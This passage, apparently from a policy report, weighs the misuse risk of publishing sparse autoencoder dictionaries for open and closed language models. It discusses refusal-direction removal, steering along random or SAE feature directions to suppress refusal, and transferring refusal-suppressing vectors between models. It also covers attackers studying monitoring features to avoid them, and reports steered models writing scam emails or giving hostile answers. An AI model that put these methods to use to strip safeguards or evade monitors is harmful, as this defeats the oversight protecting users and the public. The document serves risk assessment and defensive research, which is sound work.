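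The history of the refusal direction shows how much it matters that a method is easy to use and takes little compute. In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues noted that users could already fine-tune away a model's safety training, so the refusal direction, published four months later, let them do almost nothing new. But it took little compute and was easy to automate, and after Heretic automated it, the monthly number of new uncensored models rose almost fourfold. Experiments on the suites have mostly not measured ease of use or compute.

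Making steering easier for beginners may matter less than it seems, because they can simply download a model whose safeguards someone else has removed. Tse and colleagues divide potential attackers into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced actors, and argue that the interaction between these groups matters more than any one of them. A professional team can strip a model's safeguards once and publish the result, and ordinary users then need no skill. A suite that helped only experts could still help the other groups in this way.

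Findings about marginal risk also go out of date. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little risk in the automated search for software flaws, partly because attackers had long had other tools. They explicitly assumed that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. Google's investigators have since described attackers' use of generative models as industrial in scale, so the earlier judgement should be reassessed. Tse and colleagues want developers to test again whenever a model's training, architecture, tools or form of release changes materially. They do not list publishing a suite for an already public model as a reason to retest, but they do include steering and model editing among the attacks that worst-case tests of safeguards should cover.

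Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge that their framework does not weigh risks against benefits, so it cannot by itself determine whether something should be released, and that it cannot cover risks nobody has thought of. Even for complete models, it is unclear how much risk releasing the weights will add compared with keeping them closed, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026).

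### Readable neurons as a substitute for SAE features

Research from late 2026 suggests that a model's weights may provide part of what an SAE adds. The research concerns neurons, the units inside a model's MLPs. For each token, a neuron computes one number and adds a fixed direction, multiplied by that number, to the residual stream. A neuron resembles an SAE feature, which also has a strength and a direction, but it is already part of the model. Interpretability researchers turned to SAEs largely because neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. For example, one neuron in an image model responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

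In October 2026, Cammarata of Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread this evidence. Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90 per cent of these halves had one main job, about 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. Cammarata presents the argument as a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as a single job.

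A later Goodfire paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in more detail. Removing the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations in the model's expert layers (MLPs of which only a few run for each token) raised its prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. AI agents also wrote a short description of each neuron studied. A second model used these descriptions to predict whether a neuron would fire in a given passage, and was right 95 per cent of the time when the alternative was random text. The team accept that some neurons do mix unrelated meanings.

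Support also comes from outside Goodfire. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are as sparse a set of features as SAE features. In November, Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, examined both what makes neurons fire and what they add to a model's output. They report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

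The pair's companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, is the most relevant to misuse. In open-weight models, neurons steered behaviour about as well as trained methods, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviour in fine-tuned models. They were usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text. Using the neurons required no extra training or labelled examples.

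Other researchers doubt how far this goes. According to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of an MIT Technology Review article, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of top models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated Goodfire's sparsity test on 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, but the number they needed still grew. At the same 2.9 per cent rise in error, the smallest Gemma 3 model needed about 14,000 neurons per token and the largest about 286,000. These results do not test the claim that 90 per cent of the halves have one main job, which inneratom-ai plans to study separately.

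An SAE gives a much shorter description than neurons do. The widest Qwen-Scope suite for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base uses 100 features in each of 48 layers, or 4,800 per token, although its error is not directly comparable. Neurons also cover only the MLPs' contribution, while an SAE on the residual stream covers everything accumulated there.

The neuron findings change little for jailbreaking, since the refusal direction was already a strong alternative to a suite. They matter more for editing and for finding hidden knowledge, where a suite is useful mainly because it supplies ready-made directions for many concepts. The figures from inneratom-ai imply that the largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons, each with its own direction. Cammarata reports similar results for Kimi K3, which is so large that it appears to have no public suite. If the findings hold, publishing a suite adds less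 than it seemed to in 2024, and more of its remaining value lies in the labels. Neurons come without labels, so someone has to describe them, as Goodfire has done in a public atlas.

### How reassuring the silence is

The best reason for reassurance is that hobbyists who remove safeguards from open models tend to publish the results and name their methods. None of the surveys of uncensored models lists a published autoencoder suite among those methods. The refusal direction went from a research paper to an automated program in about a year and a half, and Gemma Scope has now been public for 28 months. If features offered a better way to uncensor a model, somebody would probably have advertised it by now. This argument is weaker for Qwen-Scope, which was released much later, in April 2026.

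The best argument against being reassured by a lack of reported harm is that serious criminals have no reason to publicise what they do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists misuse that nobody can monitor among the distinctive problems of open-weight models. A single careful attacker could do great harm without their method becoming popular. The record also comes from a period when the models with sparse autoencoder suites were small or mid-sized, so it is a poor guide to the effects of releasing suites for stronger models. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, recall that the space shuttle Challenger made nine successful launches before it exploded on the tenth. Statistically, nine successes are compatible with a failure rate as high as 28 per cent.

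Casper and colleagues add that companies disclose selectively. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. They conclude that a lack of evidence is a reason for governments to require more investigation and disclosure, and they oppose postponing such rules until there is more evidence.

This caution has a weakness too, because the suspicion that somebody is secretly misusing a suite cannot be disproved, however long nobody reports harm. *Uncertainty in security* (2025) recounts Herley's result that nobody can ever falsify a claim that a system is insecure. Security measures therefore accumulate, because it is easy to argue for a new one and hard to show that an old one is unnecessary. The suspicion justifies looking harder for misuse, but it is not evidence of danger.

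Both arguments can be right, because they concern different kinds of misuse. The lack of reported harm is fairly good evidence that suites have not become a popular way to remove safeguards, but it provides almost no evidence about rare, careful use by people who would conceal it.

### Observations that would separate the explanations

An experiment on marginal risk, usually called an uplift study, could show whether the lack of reported harm reflects the suites' low value for misuse or poor detection. Two groups of similar skill would receive the same open chat model, computing budget and time, and one group would also receive a suite with labels. The tasks should include narrow edits that leave the rest of the model intact, and judges should score whether the results work, not just whether the model complied. If the group with the suite did no better, low marginal value would be the more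 likely explanation for the lack of reports. If it did much better, undetected misuse would become more plausible.

Researchers could measure detection separately. They could make harmless changes to some models using autoencoder features and to others by fine-tuning or abliteration, then have investigators try to identify the method used on each. The share identified correctly would replace one of the invented numbers in the probability example.

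Neither experiment would show how attackers behave when the easier methods fail. Showing this would require a model whose safeguards survive both fine-tuning and removal of the refusal direction, and Tse and colleagues report that current safeguards typically do not withstand such tampering. If attackers used published features against such a model and succeeded, it would mean they had neglected the suites earlier because other methods were easier, but if they tried the features and failed, the hazard would be low.

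## What carries over to artifacts from closed models

If Anthropic, OpenAI or Google published a suite for one of its closed models, most people would have the dictionary but not the model it describes. The experiments on Gemma, Llama and Qwen therefore apply only in part, and how far depends on whether outsiders can get the weights, steer the model through a service, or only read the text it produces.

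### Three levels of access

| What an outsider can reach | Without the dictionary | With the dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Full weights | Fine-tune the model, remove the refusal direction, steer with its neurons or train a new SAE | The same, with ready-made directions that often have labels |
| A service that permits steering | Add random directions, or better ones if the service also returns activations | Add directions for chosen concepts, possibly including refusal |
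| Text only | Write prompts and train another model on the answers | The same, and study the labels, example texts and directions, but not run the SAE |

Outsiders could get the full weights of a closed model if someone stole them or the developer released the model after retiring it. The results from open models would then apply almost directly, and in the attacks tested so far, a dictionary added little to what attackers could already do with the weights. An outsider with enough hardware could also build a new dictionary. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* estimates that ten machines with eight GPUs each can collect the activations for a one-layer SAE on the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 Thinking in about six hours. Ready-made labels are also becoming easier to get. In November 2026, Neuronpedia announced 1.3 million community explanations, along with data on 8.6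 million neurons in nine models.

The main uncertainty at this level is whether results from small models apply to closed models. The experiments that measured how well SAE features jailbreak open models all used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. If a closed model has safeguards that survive fine-tuning and removal of the refusal direction, a dictionary could be more useful to an attacker than it has been so far.

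A steering service is riskier, because it lets customers change activations without holding the weights. Korznikov and colleagues found that steering Llama 3.1 8B along random directions produced the same rate of harmful compliance as steering along SAE features. At the strength they used, steering lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by less than 1 per cent, so the model refused less but kept most of its abilities. Their strongest attack, built from random directions, needed no weights, gradients or output probabilities. A customer who can add any vector to a model's activations and read the answers could therefore attempt it without a dictionary. The main hazard appears to be the ability to alter activations, which customers would still have if the dictionary were kept secret.

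A service could instead limit customers to a list of approved features. This would block random directions, but the test on Goodfire's hosted service showed that a feature with a harmless label can be enough. The host would also need to check the model's answers.

A published dictionary could matter most for a service that accepts any vector but returns only text. Finding the refusal direction requires reading activations, which such a service would not allow. But a customer could search the dictionary for features labeled as related to refusal and suppress them. Nobody appears to have tested this. It might not work well, because the researchers who successfully suppressed refusal features in Llama and Gemma had used the refusal direction to find them.

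A service that does the reverse, showing customers feature strengths but not letting them change them, has a different weakness. Refusal features weaken when a jailbreak prompt succeeds, so a customer who could watch them might learn how close a failed prompt came to working, which a refusal alone barely reveals. This possibility is also untested.

An outsider with text-only access cannot run the SAE but can still study its dictionary. Goodfire has already published material that allows this kind of study. DeepSeek R1 is open-weight, but few independent researchers have the hardware to run it, so Goodfire's page for two SAEs trained on R1, *DeepSeek-R1-SAE-l37*, also offers databases of the texts that activate each feature most strongly.

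A similar database for a closed model would show outsiders which concepts the model distinguishes. It might disclose private training text, as discussed earlier, and help them guess which features the developer uses to detect misuse. But they could not measure whether a new prompt activates those features, so they would have to try prompts and look at the answers, as attackers do now.

### Moving features between models

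Text-only access would be less of a barrier if features found in one model also worked in another. Features transfer most easily between versions of the same model. The Gemma and Llama suites showed that SAEs trained on a base model mostly work on its chat version. A dictionary for a closed model would probably also stay usable through later rounds of safety training, so a developer could not count on an update to make a published dictionary obsolete.

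Moving an artifact from one model to another requires a translation, because the same concept has different coordinates in each. *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) translates between small and large models with a linear map, plus a fixed offset, from one model's residual stream to the other's. It uses this map to transfer probes, steering vectors and the weights of whole SAEs. The transferred probes and vectors recovered much of the performance of ones made for the receiving model. Starting from a transferred SAE could also halve the compute needed to train one for the larger model.

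Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Atlas-Alignment*, started from a public suite. They took labelled features from Gemma Scope and looked for the matching directions in GPT-2, Qwen2.5, Ministral and Llama 3.1. To do so, they ran the same 500,000 texts through Gemma and the other model, and recorded the highest value of each number or feature for each text. Their best method then finds the matrix T that minimises

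‖A_s − A_c Tᵀ‖² subject to T Tᵀ = I

A_s holds the other model's activations, with one row per text, and A_c holds the strengths of the Gemma features on the same texts. The condition on T lets it rotate or reflect the space but not stretch it. Each column of T is the direction in the other model that corresponds to one Gemma feature.

Puri and colleagues tested ten concepts by steering the other models and having a language model judge whether each continuation expressed the concept. Their score is

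100 × (r − r₀) / (1 − r₀)

where r₀ is the share of continuations that express the concept without steering, and r is the share at the best steering strength. If 10 per cent mention London without steering and 55 per cent do so with it, the score is 50.

| Model steered | Random directions | Directions translated from Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1.4 | 24.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.6 | 24.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat version, one layer at a time | 1.6 to 7.4 | 27.2 to 54.5 |
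| Llama 3.1 8B, chat version, several layers at once | 1.6 | 85.1 |

The translated directions clearly carried meaning from one model family to another. The score does not measure fluency or whether the model still followed instructions, so it can't be compared with the steering scores from *AxBench*.

In October 2026, Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues reported transferring refusal between models in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*. They trained small networks to translate activations between seven chat models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They paired every model with every other in both directions, which gave 42 pairs. Around a thousand training conversations were enough to learn the translations.

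The team then took steering vectors that suppress refusal in one model and applied them to another. On three public sets of harmful requests, averaged over the model pairs, these vectors raised harmful compliance much more than vectors transferred with earlier translation methods. The team treats a vector made directly on the receiving model as the upper limit. They also transferred a probe that detects false answers. It was useful but weak, scoring between 0.66 and 0.69 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

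Both kinds of transfer require access to the receiving model's activations, to learn the translation and then to apply the vector. Someone with that access could find the refusal direction in the receiving model directly and get a better result. Transfer therefore saves work for researchers who maintain tools for many models, but it is of little use to an attacker.

*PRISM* (2026) uses a simpler linear map to transfer steering directions from a small model to a larger one in the same family, and fits the map on harmless inputs alone. If a service returned activations, a customer could learn such a map without sending suspicious-looking requests.

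None of these four studies tested a closed model. Sudakov and colleagues state that only a closed model's provider could use their method on it, while anyone can use it on open models. OpenAI could presumably move features from gpt-oss to its closed models, and Google could do the same from Gemma to Gemini, but outsiders who receive only text from those closed models could not.

Moving features the other way, from a closed model to an open one, may be easier. Puri and colleagues' method requires only a table of feature strengths from the source model. If a developer published such a table for a large set of public texts, outsiders could run the same texts through Llama and look for matching directions there. The team's results stayed strong with 50,000 texts, but a database listing only the top examples for each feature would contain much less information than a full table.

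Such a transfer would not give Llama the closed model's abilities, because steering mostly brings out what a model can already do. The outsider would gain some new directions for Llama and an idea of how the closed model organises its concepts. Learning how the model organises its concepts is the reverse-engineering that *From Flat to Hierarchical* warns about, and it probably matters more to the developer's competitors than to the public.

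### What Anthropic and OpenAI have published

Both companies have trained SAEs on closed models and described the results without releasing the SAE weights. In May 2024, Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* presented SAEs with up to 34 million features for Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of its main models. Anthropic published selected features, including some for deception, bias and dangerous content, with examples of the text that activates them.

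Anthropic strengthened a feature for scam emails, and Claude wrote a scam email it would normally refuse to write. This is a jailbreak of a closed model using an SAE feature, but it is a single example with no success rate. Anthropic pointed out that its customers cannot manipulate the model this way. The company did briefly let the public talk to a version of Claude steered to be obsessed with the Golden Gate Bridge, but Anthropic chose the feature and its strength, so people had much less control than users of Goodfire's service.

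OpenAI followed in June 2024 with *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, which described an SAE with 16 million features for GPT-4. OpenAI released the code, a set of SAEs for the small open model GPT-2, and a website for viewing some of GPT-4's features, but not the GPT-4 SAE. Neither company seems to have given a reason for withholding its SAE weights, so it is unclear whether they were worried about misuse, wanted to protect commercial secrets, or thought the weights would be useless without the model.

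Later work shows that features also influence newer closed models. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that GPT-4o gave harmful or hostile answers to ordinary questions when steered with a feature that OpenAI associated with a toxic persona. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which describes the model's safety tests, reports that suppressing the model's internal representations of being in a test made some kinds of bad behaviour more common. Steering can therefore weaken good behaviour in a strong closed model as well as in a small open one. But the developers ran these tests internally, and outsiders cannot repeat them.

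The companies have shared interpretability tools more freely for other people's models than for their own. Neuronpedia features several methods from Anthropic and its fellows, and hosts older SAEs from OpenAI. In November 2026 it listed models including Gemma, Llama, Qwen and gpt-oss, but not Claude, Gemini or OpenAI's flagship GPT models. Publishing a method helps researchers study open models without giving them artifacts from a closed one.

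### The capability argument in late 2026

Goodfire's premise that the leading open models were not capable enough to cause serious harm is much weaker in late 2026 than it was in late 2024.

On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337 on a general index of capability, and the best publicly available closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Raschka (2026) calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that a closed model had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. For Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, the gap was 177 days. These figures exclude any stronger models that the companies keep private.

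The gap is somewhat wider in hacking. Epoch AI, a research group, put it at six to seven months in October 2026 on *Open-weight models*, a page collecting its work on the subject. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Public benchmarks may also understate how far open models trail closed ones. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on.

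A lag of this size no longer means that open models are harmless. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, which draws on an evaluation by the non-profit SaferAI, reports that an earlier version, GLM-5.2, was only a few months behind leading closed models on hacking and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks in the evaluation.

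That last result weakens Goodfire's argument about capability but supports the same conclusion for a different reason. If a model already answers every request of this kind, features that suppress refusal add nothing. The marginal risk of a suite for GLM-5.2 would then depend on whether features could improve the answers, and the steering experiments give little reason to expect that.

Kimi K3.1 Pro is a harder case because its developer, Moonshot, measured the model's skill at writing working exploits and deliberately reduced it before releasing the weights (Maier, 2026). Fine-tuning would be the obvious way to look for what remains of that skill, but a suite might also help. Nobody appears to have used one for this.

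The models with public SAEs are mostly far smaller than Kimi.

| Model | Parameters | Public SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 billion | Every layer |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | Every layer, trained on programming text by an outsider |
| Largest model in Qwen-Scope | 35 billion | Every layer |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70 billion | One layer |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | Two SAEs |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 3 trillion | None found |

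Goodfire trained the SAEs for R1 and describes them in *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* as the first for a model of that scale. R1 came out in January 2025, 130 days behind the closed models by Raschka's calculation. So R1, the largest model with public SAEs, matches what the best closed models could do in about September 2024, more than two years ago.

The older models are also far behind on a second index. In *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Willison (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 in October 2026. Raschka's *A curated reference for modern language-model architectures* lists a score of 7.1 for Mistral Small 3.1, which is close to Gemma 3 27B in size and came out in the same month as that model. The two pages may use different versions of the index, but that would hardly explain such a large difference.

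Goodfire's argument may therefore still hold for the Llama, Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 models used in most of the experiments, but it is less reliable for newer small models. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a home computer matched the best models from no more than a year earlier. If that pace has continued, a strong 27-billion-parameter model from late 2026 can do roughly what the best closed models could do in late 2025. Outsiders have already published SAEs for models of this size, including *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)*, so a developer relying on the argument now would need to test the particular model's ability to cause harm.

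The argument can't be made for the strongest closed models. A developer that published a dictionary for one would instead have to argue that outsiders can't use it to steer the model because they can't reach the model's activations. This second argument holds however capable the model is, but only as long as the weights stay secret and no service lets users steer the model.

### Release, restricted access or withholding

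Releasing a closed model's dictionary would let outsiders check claims they now have to take on trust. When Anthropic reports that a feature represents being in a test, other researchers could look at the feature's examples and its similarity to other features. They could also use the feature strengths to look for the same concepts in open models. The risk from releasing only the dictionary appears low while customers receive only text, and the experiments on open models suggest the dictionary would add little to attacks even if the weights leaked.

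A broader argument for openness is that secrecy soon stops being useful. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) makes this argument about Anthropic's Mythos, a model known for its hacking ability, because freely available models had closed much of the gap. If open models gain similar abilities within months, keeping a dictionary for the closed model secret would protect very little.

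The best reply is that a few months can be valuable. Defenders can use them to fix software before attackers have an equally capable open model, and the Firefox result shows how quickly attackers could exploit any delay. Release also has smaller benefits for a closed model than for an open one, because most of the research on Gemma Scope and Llama Scope involved running the SAE and changing activations, which outsiders could not do with a closed model's dictionary. Publishing the dictionary alone would be low-risk partly because outsiders could do little with it.

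Under restricted access, the developer would keep both the weights and the dictionary, let chosen researchers read and steer features on its own machines, and record what they do. Goodfire similarly invited safety researchers to request access to its unfiltered SAEs, but it did not say what form the access would take. Access on the developer's machines would be easier to withdraw than files, which researchers could copy. Sudakov and colleagues also recommend access controls for tools that transfer steering between models, because people could use those tools to weaken safeguards.

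Critics can reply that the company would be choosing its own examiners. It could reject researchers likely to embarrass it, and people outside well-known institutions would have trouble getting access. Many of the public SAEs come from individual researchers, and having to provide an email address and pass vetting might have excluded some of them. An independent body could choose the researchers instead. Restricted access would also create the steering service that appears to be the main hazard, although a few dozen identified users are much easier to supervise than the public.

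The strongest reason to withhold a dictionary is that a developer can't take it back once it is published, whereas a developer that waits can still publish later. A developer might publish one while the weights are secure and the model accepts only text, then lose the weights to thieves or launch a steering service two years later. By then its own monitoring might also rely on the published features, and attackers could study how to avoid activating them. Withholding also protects private or commercially valuable training text, a concern separate from jailbreaks.

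However, if a model's weights were stolen, a dictionary would probably add little to the harm from the weights themselves. A developer can handle the other concerns separately, for example by leaving out private text and keeping the features in its monitoring system secret. Withholding artifacts also prevents some outside research, a loss that is easy to overlook because the research never takes place. Anthropic and OpenAI have used features to argue that they understand why their models misbehave, but outside researchers cannot directly check where that understanding is wrong without access to the features, the activations or the model.
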